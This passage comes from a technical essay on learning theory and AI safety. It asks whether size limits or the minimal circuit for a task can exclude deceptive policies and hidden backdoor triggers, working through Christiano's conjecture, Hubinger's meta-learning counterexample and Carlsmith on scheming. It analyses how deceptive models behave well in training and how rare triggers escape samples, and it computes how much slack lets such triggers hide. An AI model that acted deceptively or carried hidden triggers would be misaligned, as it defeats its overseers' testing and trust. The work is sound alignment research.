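Li and colleagues tried to remove the dependence by using Kolmogorov complexity, which they call "an absolute and objective notion" because universal computers can simulate one another. Changing the programming language therefore changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant depends on the two languages and can be arbitrarily large. At ε = 0.01, a constant of 1,000 bits changes the sample bound by about 69,000 examples. Keinath-Esmail and Louis also cite a dilemma that Sven Neth posed for prediction methods based on Kolmogorov complexity. Practical predictions require computable approximations, but the argument that the choice of language doesn't matter applies only to the uncomputable ideal.

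The theorem requires only that we choose the language before seeing the data. Suppose a hypothesis takes 10,000 bits in one language and 10 bits in another. With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the weighted bound limits its error to 6.9% if we chose the first language in advance and to about 0.01% if we chose the second. Both guarantees are correct. We could also adopt both languages in advance and use whichever description is shorter, adding one bit to identify the language. But if we invent a language after seeing the sample, we can give a one-bit name to any hypothesis that fits the sample, and the guarantee no longer holds.

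Sterkenburg's October 2025 sequel to the 2024 paper quotes the textbook authors Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, who conclude that there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

### Simplicity as a property of classes

Sterkenburg nevertheless defends a version of Occam's razor that applies to classes of hypotheses instead of individual ones. A class's simplicity is measured by its VC dimension, which depends on how its hypotheses label instances, not on how they are described. Shalizi's 168 rules form a simple class in this sense because their VC dimension is at most 7, however long each rule is.

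This measure can conflict with other ideas of simplicity. The sine curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because there are arbitrarily large sets of points for which each possible labeling is produced by some value of α. Sterkenburg thinks it reasonable to call this class complex, since it can fit almost anything.

The defense is a means-ends argument. A learner that picks the best-fitting hypothesis in a class is guaranteed to come close to the best one available, whatever the distribution, only if the class has finite VC dimension. The guarantee is stronger when the dimension is lower. Anyone who wants such a guarantee therefore has a reason to choose as simple a class as their knowledge of the problem allows. Without that last condition, the advice would be to choose a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn.

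The justification is also relative to the chosen class, because the learner may reliably find the best hypothesis in a class that contains only bad ones. Sterkenburg accepts computer scientist Pedro Domingos's objection that the theory gives no guidance on choosing a class that contains a good hypothesis.

The sequel extends the argument to learners that do not commit to one small class. *Structural risk minimization* arranges many classes in a sequence and selects the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its error rate on the sample and a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class. The learner stands to gain a lot if the truth is simple, and it loses little otherwise. Take 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If the best hypothesis is in the 25th class, Sterkenburg's formulas give a bound on the excess error that is a little more than half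 the bound for searching the largest class directly. If it appears only in the 100th, the bound is about 2% worse than for the direct search.

This is Sterkenburg's answer to the charge of circularity suggested by the philosopher John Norton's work. Norton holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for background facts about the subject. If so, a preference for simplicity is justified only where we already know that the world is simple in the relevant way. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can be a good strategy without that knowledge. I find this defense of the strategy persuasive, but someone still has to order the classes, and a bad order makes the favorable case unlikely. Sterkenburg also concedes that the theory doesn't formally link the preference to the simplicity of individual hypotheses.

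### What remains in dispute

The parties disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Louis wrote in the mailing-list thread that the failure of the anti-Occam construction is "not fatal" to Herrmann's main arguments. None of the parties thinks the theorem shows that a short description makes a hypothesis more likely to be true. They disagree about whether Occam algorithms depend on a hidden assumption of similarity, and about what to call the benefit that remains. Keinath-Esmail and Louis consider it pragmatic, because length is convenient for organizing a search. Sterkenburg considers it epistemic, because it serves the goal of accurate prediction, but attributes it to the class of hypotheses.

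On all these accounts, the guarantee comes from limiting the set of candidates before the data arrive, so it gives no information about the inner workings of the hypothesis the learner selects. Sterkenburg makes the related point that all guarantees of this kind describe how reliable a method is before it sees the sample, and that strictly speaking they imply nothing about the particular hypothesis it returns, except that a reliable method chose it.

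The bound depends little on the content of the candidate hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis on a list gives the right answer on one very rare instance, and we replace each with a version that differs only in giving the wrong answer there. The new list is the same length, so the sample bound does not change. If the sample omits the rare instance, as it almost certainly will, every hypothesis that fitted before has a counterpart that fits now. Yet every hypothesis the learner could return now has a trigger, the rare instance on which it gives the wrong answer.

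This exchange makes almost no difference to generalization, but it would prevent exclusion. In the running example, the three-gate limit excluded the trigger at 1101 because of which circuits have at most three gates, whereas the Occam theorem depends only on how many such circuits there are.

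## Whether the smallest circuit can be deceptive

A size limit excludes only behaviors that take more gates than it allows, so we begin with the smallest circuit that performs a task. If that circuit can be deceptive, no size limit that permits a solution excludes deception, because any such limit also permits the smallest circuit.

A circuit is deceptive here if it performs a task well only as a means to some other end and would stop once good performance no longer served that end. Christiano called such a circuit a "daemon" in *Open question* and suspected that the smallest circuit for a task is never one.

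### Christiano's argument

The argument has three steps.

1. A deceptive circuit predicts well because it has worked out that doing so serves its own ends. Some of its gates carry out this reasoning, and on every input in the task they reach the answer "yes, predict well".
2. If we remove those gates and put a constant "yes" in their place, the circuit performs the task equally well with fewer gates.
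3. The deceptive circuit was therefore not the smallest. The smallest circuit contains no such reasoning, so it can never reach the answer "no".

Christiano also described the intuition by saying that a deceptive predictor still has to predict, so it must contain a smaller circuit that makes the predictions. We may not know how to extract that circuit, but the smallest circuit for the task is at least as small as any we could extract.

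The argument applies to the trigger at 1101 in the running example. If the task never includes 1101, we can delete two of the circuit's four gates and get the target, which does equally well on the task.

The same argument applies to more elaborate triggers. A comment under Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), the main reply to Christiano, describes a model that behaves well until it receives the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Its trainers cannot produce that input, so no test would reveal the behavior. But the circuit has to multiply two 1,024-bit numbers to recognize the factors, which takes roughly ten million gates by the schoolbook method. The smallest circuit omits those gates unless the task needs them for something else.

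A smallest circuit can still be wrong on inputs outside its sample. For example, when the sample contained only 1100 and 0100, the smallest consistent hypothesis was "attribute 1 is yes", which leaves out a requirement of the target. Christiano's argument concerns additions to a solution and does not rule out mistakes of this kind.

The weak point in Christiano's argument is the assumption that we can replace the reasoning with a constant. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a model that stores the conclusion that it should perform well for now, instead of repeating the reasoning each time. Storing the conclusion takes much less computation than deriving it. However, a circuit that never re-examines its stored "yes" is no different from one with a constant "yes". To be deceptive, it needs at least a few gates that respond when conditions change, and by Christiano's argument the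 smallest circuit would not have those either. The argument fails only if those gates also do something the task requires.

### Missing definitions and obfuscation

Christiano thought the most serious difficulty was "understanding what we are talking about". He had no precise definition of a daemon, optimization or a generic problem, and expected better concepts to emerge from work on the question.

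One commenter tried defining a daemon as a circuit that shows more optimization than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict, with moderate accuracy, a capable agent whose behavior includes some random noise. The smallest good predictor leaves out the noise, because memorizing it would take extra gates. Its output therefore serves the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent's actual behavior does, and that alone qualifies it as a daemon under the definition.

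The phrase "solves the task" also needs a definition. The smallest circuit that correctly predicts one day's temperature is a constant, which is useless for the next day. The smallest circuit that achieves the best possible score may be very different from the smallest one that achieves a passing score.

The commenter Wei Dai raised a case that the argument does not cover. Humans evolved goals such as eating tasty food and making friends, which led to reproductive success in the ancestral environment. They lacked the computing power to work out how to pursue reproductive success directly. A smallest circuit might similarly save gates by pursuing goals that help with its task, then keep pursuing them in an environment where they no longer help.

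Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An *upstream* daemon pursues something that leads to good performance during training, as food leads to offspring. A *downstream* daemon pursues something that results from good performance, such as its own survival, and performs well to get it. The argument applies only to downstream daemons, because an upstream daemon has no reasoning about whether to perform well that could be removed.

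Christiano considered upstream daemons much more likely than downstream ones but easier to deal with, since testing in a wider range of situations could expose them. A downstream daemon would look for the first chance to misbehave without being noticed. A proof of the conjecture would therefore leave the more likely problem, upstream daemons, unsolved.

The other difficulty Christiano named was that the parts of a computation can be tangled together, in the extreme case because someone has obfuscated the circuit. The natural way to prove the conjecture would be to find a procedure that turns any deceptive circuit into a smaller one that performs the same task. No efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated circuit, because it would have to pick out the gates that make the predictions. Christiano concluded that this rules out "most of the obvious strategies".

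The conjecture could still be true. A commenter pointed out that it only requires a smaller circuit to exist, so the procedure for finding one can be arbitrarily slow. Obfuscation also generally makes a circuit larger, in which case the original is already a smaller circuit that does the same job. But allowing a slow procedure is not enough for a proof, because exhaustive search finds the smallest circuit for any task without showing whether that circuit is deceptive. Obfuscation is a more direct obstacle for anyone who has to inspect a given circuit. Later work turned that inspection problem into a game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who looks for it.

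### Tasks that already involve an agent

Other commenters looked for tasks whose smallest circuit would contain an agent because the task involves predicting one. In one example, the circuit must predict what a person will answer after thinking about a question for t steps, where t is any number up to 100. An obvious design chains 100 copies of a circuit that simulates one step of thought, then adds a selector that picks the answer reached after step t. If answers are 1,000 bits long, the selector needs about 300,000 gates.

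A smaller circuit has no selector and always returns the answer after step 100. Suppose the simulated person resolves to leave the answer unchanged after step t on any question that might come up in training. The smaller circuit is then correct on every training question. But on a question that clearly comes from outside training, removing the selector's gates lets the person use the spare steps to deceive, by choosing an answer that serves their own purposes.

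Another commenter asked why the circuit shouldn't simulate just one step, since that would make it even smaller. A one-step circuit works if the answer never changes after the first step. If some training questions require all 100 steps, it gets them wrong, so the full chain is necessary.

It is harder to tell whether the smallest circuit would simulate the person's ability to recognize training questions. Christiano's argument suggests, but does not prove, that the circuit could leave this ability out. The example's author doubted this for a mind built like a neural network, also without proof, because the parts responsible for the ability would probably also affect ordinary answers, though perhaps only in ways that look like noise.

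The other example is a circuit that learns to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games, so that we can choose the best replies. The opponent knows that later games will differ from the training games. Throughout training, it plays a decoy strategy, chosen so that the best reply is as vulnerable as possible to a counterattack. The smallest accurate predictor models the decoy but leaves out the opponent's plan to abandon it. So we win the training games by relying on the circuit's predictions, then lose when the games change and the opponent exploits the replies we have learned.

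A more general version needs no opponent. Suppose the task is to write out the first few thousand steps of any Turing machine, given its description, which has a certain length. One such machine might simulate a scheming person. Given that machine's description as input, even the smallest circuit for the task computes everything the scheming person does.

Christiano answered that the conjecture would have to be restricted to "generic" problems, which do not have goal-directed agents built into them. This seems reasonable, because a circuit that simulates an agent when the task requires it is solving the task as specified. But without a definition of "generic", we cannot tell whether a counterexample refutes the conjecture or falls outside it. Christiano's own example of a task, predicting human behavior, has agents built into it.

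Requiring the smallest circuit also doesn't settle choices that the task leaves open. Suppose a small circuit finds the shortest route through a set of cities by trying every order, and returns the first one it tries if several are equally short. Someone who wanted the traveler to start with a particular city could make the circuit try those routes first, which might take no more gates than any other order. Christiano's argument doesn't rule out this bias, because removing it would not make the circuit smaller.

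### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger wrote the reply while at OpenAI, with guidance from Christiano. Hubinger grants that the smallest circuit may be too small to contain deceptive reasoning, but argues that it might still learn something deceptive while it runs. In *meta-learning*, a system learns how to learn a new task from the data it receives about that task.

The construction models each task as a *Markov decision process*, in which a policy (a rule for choosing actions) moves between states and collects rewards. Write V_T(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect on task T. Take a set of N tasks and a required average score B, and let π_learn be the smallest circuit whose average score over the tasks is at least B. Hubinger makes two assumptions:

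- π_learn works by searching for a good policy for the task it faces and then running that policy;
- on at least one task in the set, the search finds a deceptive policy.

He then joins the tasks into a single task, T*. Each state of T* is a state of one of the original tasks, marked to show which task it comes from. T* begins by picking one of the N tasks at random, with equal probabilities, and from then on follows the rules of that task alone. The expected reward of a policy on T* is therefore its average over the original tasks:

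V_T*(π) = (1/N) · Σ V_T(π), summed over the N tasks.

A circuit scores at least B on T* exactly when its average over the original tasks is at least B. The same circuits qualify in both cases, so π_learn is also the smallest circuit for T*. Some of T*'s starting states belong to the task on which π_learn finds and runs a deceptive policy, so T* is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

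A circuit with no unnecessary gates could still run a policy with unnecessary reasoning because, according to Hubinger, the fastest way to search for a policy does not find the fastest policy. The circuit needs gates for the search and for a stage that can run whatever the search finds. T steps of computation can be turned into about T log T gates, so a stage that can run any program for a million steps takes roughly 20 million gates, whether the program is honest or deceptive. Christiano's argument relies on deceptive reasoning needing additional gates, but here the circuit already needs those gates to run the learned policy.

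The assumption that the search finds something deceptive rests on an argument about short programs. A short program can combine a simple objective with a powerful method of pursuing it. Many such programs would do well in training because being selected helps them achieve their objectives later. Most simple objectives are not what the trainers wanted. If the search inside the circuit favors short programs, it may well choose one of these deceptive programs. Hubinger adds that this reasoning does not apply straightforwardly to actual machine-learning systems.

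Hubinger also uses "deceptive" more broadly than Christiano's question suggests, to cover any policy that generalizes badly enough to cause a malign failure, whether or not the policy reasons about its training. Hubinger acknowledges that the outer circuit is in a sense aimed at the right goal, since it searches for a policy that solves the task.

### How much the construction proves

A commenter observed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It would work equally well for any other property, such as a preference for odd numbers. If the smallest circuit for a set of tasks shows the property on one of them, there is a single task whose smallest circuit shows it. The proof doesn't use the assumption about searching either.

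The converse is trivial because a single task is also a set of tasks, so the commenter described the result as an equivalence between two open problems. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than the post suggested. He said the search assumption was there to make the other one plausible, and that he would be much less confident of a similar assumption about most other properties.

The reply is fair, but it means the case against Christiano's conjecture depends on how plausible the assumptions are. The proof joins tasks and does not show that any circuit is deceptive. To refute the conjecture outright, someone would have to identify a set of tasks and prove that their smallest circuit learns a deceptive policy.

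### Whether the smallest circuit would search

Critics have mostly disputed the search assumption, using the same reasoning as Christiano. If the smallest circuit has no unnecessary reasoning about deception, it should have no unnecessary search either. It could contain the right policies and use a series of tests to identify the task and select the policy. On this view, people use machine learning because they don't know how to write the solution directly, and a direct solution would be smaller.

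Hubinger expects storing a separate policy for each task to take fewer gates than learning when there are few tasks. But each new task adds another stored policy, while a learning procedure can stay the same size. If the learning procedure takes 20 million gates and each stored policy takes 10,000, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 2,000 tasks. A critic pointed out that looking up an answer in a huge table can be very fast. That doesn't make the circuit smaller, because its size includes the gates for every entry, whether or not a given input uses them.

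Hubinger's other example was finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. He would be surprised if anything were much better than a method like gradient descent, which repeatedly moves downhill. The critic granted that a lookup table would do worse but still expected the best solution to combine good heuristics instead of doing a general search. A program can also combine a table with search. For example, a board game program might store the outcomes of the most common endgames and calculate the others when it needs them.

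With 100 input bits, almost every labeling needs a circuit of at least 2¹⁰⁰/1,000 gates, or about 10²⁷. By the same T log T estimate, a search is smaller than a complete table of that size unless it takes more than about 10²⁵ steps. But this comparison leaves out the critic's heuristics. Any labeling that a fast search can compute has some structure, which a smaller circuit might exploit directly.

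The striking-out procedure is a case where the smallest circuit has to learn. The task is to label a new instance given 100 labeled examples of an unknown conjunction over 100 attributes. Striking out accepts the instance exactly when, for every attribute, at least one positive example has the same value as the instance. A circuit can check this with about 50,000 gates. The smallest circuit that gives these answers is no larger, so it cannot store a separate rule for each of the 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) possible conjunctions and has to work out the label from the examples.

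But this circuit learns only conjunctions, and a list of required attributes cannot contain a plan to deceive. Hubinger's conclusion therefore requires more than learning inside a small circuit. The circuit must also search a set of policies rich enough to include deceptive ones, such as general programs, and select a deceptive one on at least one task. This assumption is harder to justify when the learning procedure is more specialized.

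Hubinger also cites Ortega and colleagues, who argued that meta-learning can arise spontaneously when a system of limited capacity learns from a single source of data. A commenter objected that their proof is about when such data are equivalent to data from several sources, not whether the trained system searches for anything. Hubinger accepted this description of the proof but took the broader lesson to be that a model can learn a learning algorithm even when its task does not explicitly require one.

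### Passing the size penalty on

In Hubinger's construction, we select the outer circuit for its small size, but nothing makes that circuit select small policies. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". A training process would solve it if the models it produces used the same process for all their own learning.

This is difficult because no known method of finding small circuits is much better in general than exhaustive search. An outer circuit that minimized its policies would therefore need an enormous number of gates. Selecting the smallest outer circuit favors one whose search uses fewer gates, and that search may produce a policy that is not minimal and has room for deception.

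In a 2021 comment under *Open question*, Christiano called Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer". He then asked whether selecting for small circuits causes the deception, or whether the search that the circuit carries out causes it and the selection is an "innocent bystander". If the search is the cause, a penalty on computation might still be useful, provided we could get the model to apply the same penalty in its own learning.

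Christiano sketched how this might work for a forecast that nobody can check for decades. Suppose a model looks for a predictor that does well on a small set of practice questions, then uses it to make the forecast. A human evaluator has to judge the forecast by how the model found the predictor. The model could instead have searched with a penalty on computation and found a different predictor. If the evaluator understands why the penalized search is safer, they will trust its forecast more whenever the two predictors disagree. Training the model to satisfy the evaluator would then encourage it to use the penalized search.

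This works only if the penalized search finds predictors about as good as the others. The evaluator also has to know which search the model used, and obfuscation could conceal that. Christiano wrote that it was "totally unclear" whether anyone could apply the approach recursively, but he thought it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not scare people away from the approach.

In a 2024 discussion, Hubinger said he had once thought a preference for small circuits might rule out deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to be selected. He no longer thought so, and finding any preference that would rule it out seemed to him "quite out of reach". He had more hope of making progress through experiments.

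### Networks of fixed size

Training a neural network is not a search for the smallest circuit. Christiano thought the question had little importance in its own right, because almost all practical learning methods strongly favor short descriptions. For example, a network that uses the same weights in many places has a short description relative to the amount of computation it does. He valued the question for the concepts an answer might produce.

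Hubinger's opponent in the 2024 discussion made a stronger objection, that deep learning adjusts the parameters of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching over programs or circuits of different sizes. The opponent concluded that theories about a preference for short programs, fast programs or small circuits do not apply, and that researchers should rely on the mainstream literature about how neural networks generalize.

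This objection counts against Christiano's hope as much as against Hubinger's counterexample. A network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic whether or not some of that arithmetic serves deceptive reasoning, so removing the deceptive reasoning would not make it smaller.

Hubinger replied that it is "trivially easy" to adapt the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does so in his own analyses. The opponent did not see how and asked for an example. One way to adapt it is to count parameter settings. Suppose a network has N parameters of one bit each, and a function requires particular values for only k of them. Then 2^(N−k) of the 2^N possible settings, or a fraction 2^(−k), compute this function. A function that requires ten fewer parameters has about a thousand times as many settings. If training picked at random among the settings that perform well, it would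 strongly favor functions that need few parameters, even though the network's size never changes.

This answers the claim that a fixed size makes simplicity irrelevant, but it does not show that training picks settings in a similar way. It also measures how many parameters a function needs, which is closer to description length than to computation. Hubinger considered a preference for short descriptions more dangerous than a preference for less computation.

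Another commenter suggested that training favors weights with a small sum of squares, and that Hubinger's construction could probably use this sum in place of circuit size. The joining step still works, because the same policies qualify before and after joining, whatever quantity we minimize. The assumptions about search and deception would still need separate support.

Computation may also matter in a fixed network, because reasoning about whether to behave well leaves less of the network's limited capacity for the task. Carlsmith discusses designing training to penalize such reasoning more heavily. Scheming might have an advantage because a schemer can have a simpler goal than an honest model. In some rough calculations, Carlsmith estimates this advantage at around 100 parameters. If the disadvantage of the extra reasoning is much larger than the advantage of the simpler goal, even a moderate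 preference for speed might prevent scheming.

Recent work suggests a closer connection between training and circuit size. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. It defines a complexity measure R that adds up the sizes of a network's weights, giving more importance to those that affect the output more. A network with a low R can lose most of its connections without much change in its output. For an error of ε, it needs only R²/ε² connections, up to a constant factor, however large it was originally. The reduced network can then be turned into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates of about the same size. Jacot also proves that small circuits can be turned into networks with a low R.

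Together these results imply that minimizing R yields a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. They concern functions that circuits can only approximate, and they require some smoothness. The theory centers on functions for which the required circuit size grows faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. Published measurements of how language models improve with data suggest that their tasks are well within this range. A network of fixed size can thus behave like a much smaller circuit, which weakens the objection that its size never changes.

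Jacot has not proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches the minimum. He leaves this as a goal for future work, probably with a different complexity measure. Even at the minimum, the guarantee allows a circuit much larger than the task needs. Ignoring constants, a task that needs 1,000 gates could get a million-gate circuit. Christiano's argument applies only to the smallest possible circuit, and a much smaller excess is enough to defeat it. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) considers circuits whose gates compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold. It shows that a single extra gate can make a correct circuit of this kind fail on a chosen block of inputs and nowhere else.

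## What approximate minimality excludes and what it lets through

Christiano's argument covers only the smallest circuit for a task, but an efficient learner usually returns a larger one. Comparing two quantities shows how much larger it can be before a size limit stops excluding an unwanted behavior. The comparison is derived from the definitions and is not a published theorem, and its numbers are illustrative.

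### Slack and the cost gap

Fix a sample, and let s be the size of the smallest hypothesis consistent with it. The *slack*, k, is the amount by which the permitted size exceeds s, so the learner may return any consistent hypothesis of size up to s + k. Next, fix an unwanted behavior, and let s_B be the size of the smallest consistent hypothesis that shows it. The *cost gap* is the difference

g = s_B − s.

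A size limit alone excludes a behavior exactly when the slack k is less than the size gap g, because every consistent hypothesis with the behavior is then over the limit. If k is g or more, at least one such hypothesis is within the limit.

In the running example with four attributes, suppose the sample contains every instance except 1101. Two labelings fit it. The target takes two gates, and the version with a trigger at 1101 takes four, two more than the target. A slack of one gate therefore excludes the trigger, while a slack of two permits it.

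The gap depends on the sample. If the sample also contains 1101, no consistent hypothesis has this trigger, however much slack is allowed. The gap can also be zero. Suppose that in every example of a smaller sample, attribute 4 is yes exactly when attribute 1 is. Then "attribute 4 is yes and attribute 3 is no" fits the sample with two gates, just as the target does. If nothing smaller fits, even a learner that finds the exact minimum may return this rule, which goes wrong when attributes 1 and 4 differ.

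The gap also depends on how broadly we describe the behavior. The gap for "has a trigger somewhere" is the smallest gap among the individual triggers, so a limit can exclude one trigger and still permit another with a smaller gap. A safety guarantee usually needs the broad description.

### The cost of adding a trigger

We can bound the gap from above by building a hypothesis with the behavior and counting its gates. Take any consistent hypothesis h, a circuit T that answers yes on the trigger inputs, and a circuit b that computes the alternative behavior. Define

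h′(x) = b(x) if T(x) is yes, and h(x) otherwise.

A circuit for h′ computes all three and then selects an answer with the formula (T AND b) OR ((NOT T) AND h), which takes four gates. If T never fires on the sample, h′ gives the same answers there as h, so it is consistent too. Taking the smallest consistent hypothesis as h, we get

g ≤ size(T) + size(b) + 4.

The right-hand side does not include the size of h, so adding a given trigger and behavior to a circuit of a billion gates takes no more extra gates than adding them to a circuit of a hundred. Exception lists are the special case in which b reverses the output of h.

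Suppose the smallest consistent circuit has 1,000,000 gates. Let the trigger be an exact match with one 200-bit pattern, which takes at most 199 AND gates and 200 NOT gates, or 399 total. Let the alternative behavior b take 10,000 gates. The addition then adds at most 10,403 gates, about 1% of the circuit. It may need far fewer, because it can reuse gates in h. If h already computes b as an intermediate step, the addition needs only 403 gates, or 0.04%.

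For this circuit, a limit of s^1.1 is about 3.98 million gates, even though the exponent is close to 1. That leaves room for 286 additions of 10,403 gates, each with its own trigger and behavior. If all the triggers lead to the same behavior, each one after the first takes only 400 gates, so more than 7,400 fit.

These additions don't violate any guarantee of the Occam theorem. A mistake on one input in a million has about a 93% chance of not showing up in the 70,000 examples that are enough for 1,000-bit hypotheses. If it doesn't show up, a hypothesis with such a rare trigger is still consistent with the examples, and its error is at most 10⁻⁶ higher than the original's.

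A circuit of a million gates needs a much larger sample for the same guarantee. Its description takes about 42 bits per gate, so the bound is about 2.9 billion examples, and a trigger with probability 10⁻⁶ would almost certainly appear among them. A sample this large therefore excludes common triggers, but a slightly more specific trigger can still be absent from it. If the instances are uniformly random, a trigger that checks 20 attributes fires about once in a million instances, while one that checks 35 fires about once in 34 billion. The 35-attribute trigger takes at most 69 gates and has a probability of about 0.92 of being absent from 2.9 billion examples.

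More generally, a trigger has to check roughly log₂ m attributes, plus a few more, to make it unlikely that any of m uniformly random examples will match it. Each doubling of the sample therefore adds at most about two gates to a hidden trigger. When β is above zero, the size limit in the definition of an Occam algorithm grows much faster, as a power of m. All these probabilities are for a trigger chosen in advance. A learner that picks its trigger after seeing the sample can avoid every example by choosing an instance that is missing from the sample.

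### Additive, multiplicative and polynomial slack

The bound on the gap does not grow with s, so the form of the size limit makes a large difference. The following table uses the 10,403 added gates from the example.

| Size limit | Slack at s = 1,000,000 | Additions that fit | Smallest s at which one fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s + 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | none |
| 1.1 · s | 100,000 | 9 | 104,030 |
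| 2 · s | 1,000,000 | 96 | 10,403 |
| s^1.1 | 2.98 million | 286 | about 7,300 |
| s² | about 10¹² | about 96 million | 103 |

As the task gets harder, only additive slack can stay below the fixed number of gates that an unwanted behavior adds. Multiplicative slack, however small the percentage, grows with the size of the smallest circuit and eventually allows the addition. Polynomial slack allows it sooner. To exclude every unwanted addition, additive slack must be smaller than the smallest of them. A slack of 1,000 gates excludes the 10,000-gate behavior but still allows the circuit's answer to be reversed on two chosen 200-bit patterns, which takes at most 403 gates per pattern.

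Efficient learners cannot generally guarantee additive slack. For circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates, they cannot guarantee even polynomial slack if the cryptographic assumptions described earlier are correct. So for circuits, the size limits that would exclude a small trigger are tighter than any that an efficient learner is guaranteed to meet.

Conjunctions do better because of what they can express, not because of their size. The greedy cover learner has multiplicative slack of about ln m, which would leave ample room for rare triggers if conjunctions could express them, but a short list of requirements cannot express "except on this one instance". Adding a new requirement to a conjunction makes it reject half of the instances it used to accept, so if instances are uniformly random, each positive example has an even chance of exposing the addition. This limit on what conjunctions can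 express is also why the class is not closed under exception lists.

### Proving that a behavior is excluded

We can show that a size limit permits a behavior by exhibiting one consistent circuit within the limit that has the behavior. To show that the limit excludes it, we must prove that no such circuit exists. This is a *circuit lower bound*, a proof that a task takes at least a certain number of gates.

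For simple targets we can prove such a bound. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) starts from the elementary fact that a circuit whose answer depends on N inputs has at least N − 1 gates, since each gate joins at most two signals into one. The target is again "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 3 is no", now with 200 attributes, and we assume the sample is rich enough that nothing smaller fits. Consider a hypothesis that differs from the target on a single instance.

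The target ignores attribute 2, so the instances it accepts come in pairs that differ only in attribute 2, and their number is even. Reversing one answer makes the number odd. The altered rule therefore can't ignore any attribute, because ignoring one would make the number even, and so it needs at least 199 two-input gates. It also needs a NOT gate, because changing attribute 3 from no to yes can turn its answer from yes to no, which AND and OR gates alone can't do. If the trigger is the instance where attribute 3 is no and all the others are yes, 200 gates are enough. The difference in size is then exactly 198 gates, and a slack of up to 197 gates excludes this trigger. With four attributes, the same reasoning gives the gap of 2 found above.

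This method fails for a circuit of a million gates over 200 attributes. Such a circuit probably depends on all 200 attributes even without the trigger, so the lower bound of 199 gates is the same for the versions with and without it and cannot distinguish them.

The stronger lower bounds that exist are still far too weak for exclusion. Most of them come from *gate elimination*, in which we fix the inputs one at a time, show that each step makes at least a certain number of gates redundant, and add up those numbers. According to Yianni and Allahyar, Blum proved a bound of about 3n gates for a function of n inputs, and more than thirty years passed before anyone proved a coefficient above 3. Li and Yang then obtained about 3.1n, and Mishra and Santhanam have since proved about 4n for a function that an efficient algorithm can compute. These results allow any function of two bits as a gate.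 With 200 inputs, a bound of 4n rules out only circuits with fewer than 800 gates. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reports that one formalization of the method cannot give bounds better than 5n.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that no one has proved that any function in NP needs circuits that grow faster than linearly. OpenAI proved a slightly higher than linear lower bound, of order m√(log m) for circuits with m inputs, and Wu and Wang (2026) extended it to circuits with certain more powerful gates in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*. But the function they used belongs to a much larger class than NP, one that allows exponential running time and help from an NP solver, and the bound has been proved for infinitely many input lengths, but not for all. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠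 VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the proof concerns circuits that add and multiply, which may be much weaker than circuits of logic gates, and that it gives no technique for logic circuits.

Even a proof that some NP problem needs more than polynomially many gates, which would imply P ≠ NP, would not settle whether a given slack excludes a given behavior. The added-trigger construction shows that the gap in minimum circuit size in the example is at most 10,403 gates. Finding where the gap lies within that bound would require knowing the minimum sizes of two circuits of about a million gates each to within about 1%, and nobody has a general method for this. We have upper bounds on such gaps but almost no lower bounds, so we can often show that a limit is too loose but rarely that it is tight enough.

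### Limits on program length

Another weakness of limits on program length is that a short program can run for a very long time. Suppose the alternative behavior is a search for the best plan, and its running time rises from a million steps to a trillion. By the T log T estimate, a circuit for it becomes about two million times larger, but the program grows by only about 20 bits because only one number in it has to change.

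The number of extra bits is therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated the added behavior or its trigger is. For example, a trigger that recognizes the factors of RSA-2048 takes roughly ten million gates as a circuit, but as a program it needs only a multiplication routine and the 2,048 bits of the number.

If a behavior needs a long program, it also needs many gates, because a list of a circuit's gates is itself a description of the behavior. The program may still run quickly, since a long program may do little more than look up an entry in a table. A behavior that needs many gates may have a short program, but by the same T log T estimate, any such program must run for a long time.

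### What a limit permits and what a learner produces

The size limit may permit hypotheses that no learner ever returns. Comparing the slack with the size gap gives a worst case over all learners that respect the limit, including one designed to hide a trigger. A particular learner may leave far less room for unwanted behavior than its size guarantee allows.

A program synthesizer can return programs larger than necessary without evident harm. *Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) presents PolyGen, a synthesizer that writes small programs of nested if-then-else statements from input-output examples. PolyGen is an Occam algorithm with high probability, so its programs may be polynomially larger than the smallest that fits the examples. In a comparison on 100 tasks, PolyGen solved more than nine times as many as Esolver, which always returns the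 smallest program that fits, and it needed almost the same number of examples to get a program right.

Their analysis of a third synthesizer, Eusolver, shows that excess size tends to come from memorized answers, much like those in a table that stores the sample. In one case, the target returns x + 1, y + 1 or z + 1, depending on its inputs. If constants are available, Eusolver covers the nine examples with the constants −1 through 5 instead. Each constant takes little code, but the number of constants grows with the sample, and Ji and colleagues prove that Eusolver is not an Occam algorithm. Eusolver needed 393 examples to find a correct program for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, while PolyGen needed 10.

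Nothing in PolyGen's search favors adding a rare trigger, because the search adds terms and conditions only to account for examples. But PolyGen's size guarantee would be the same if it added one.

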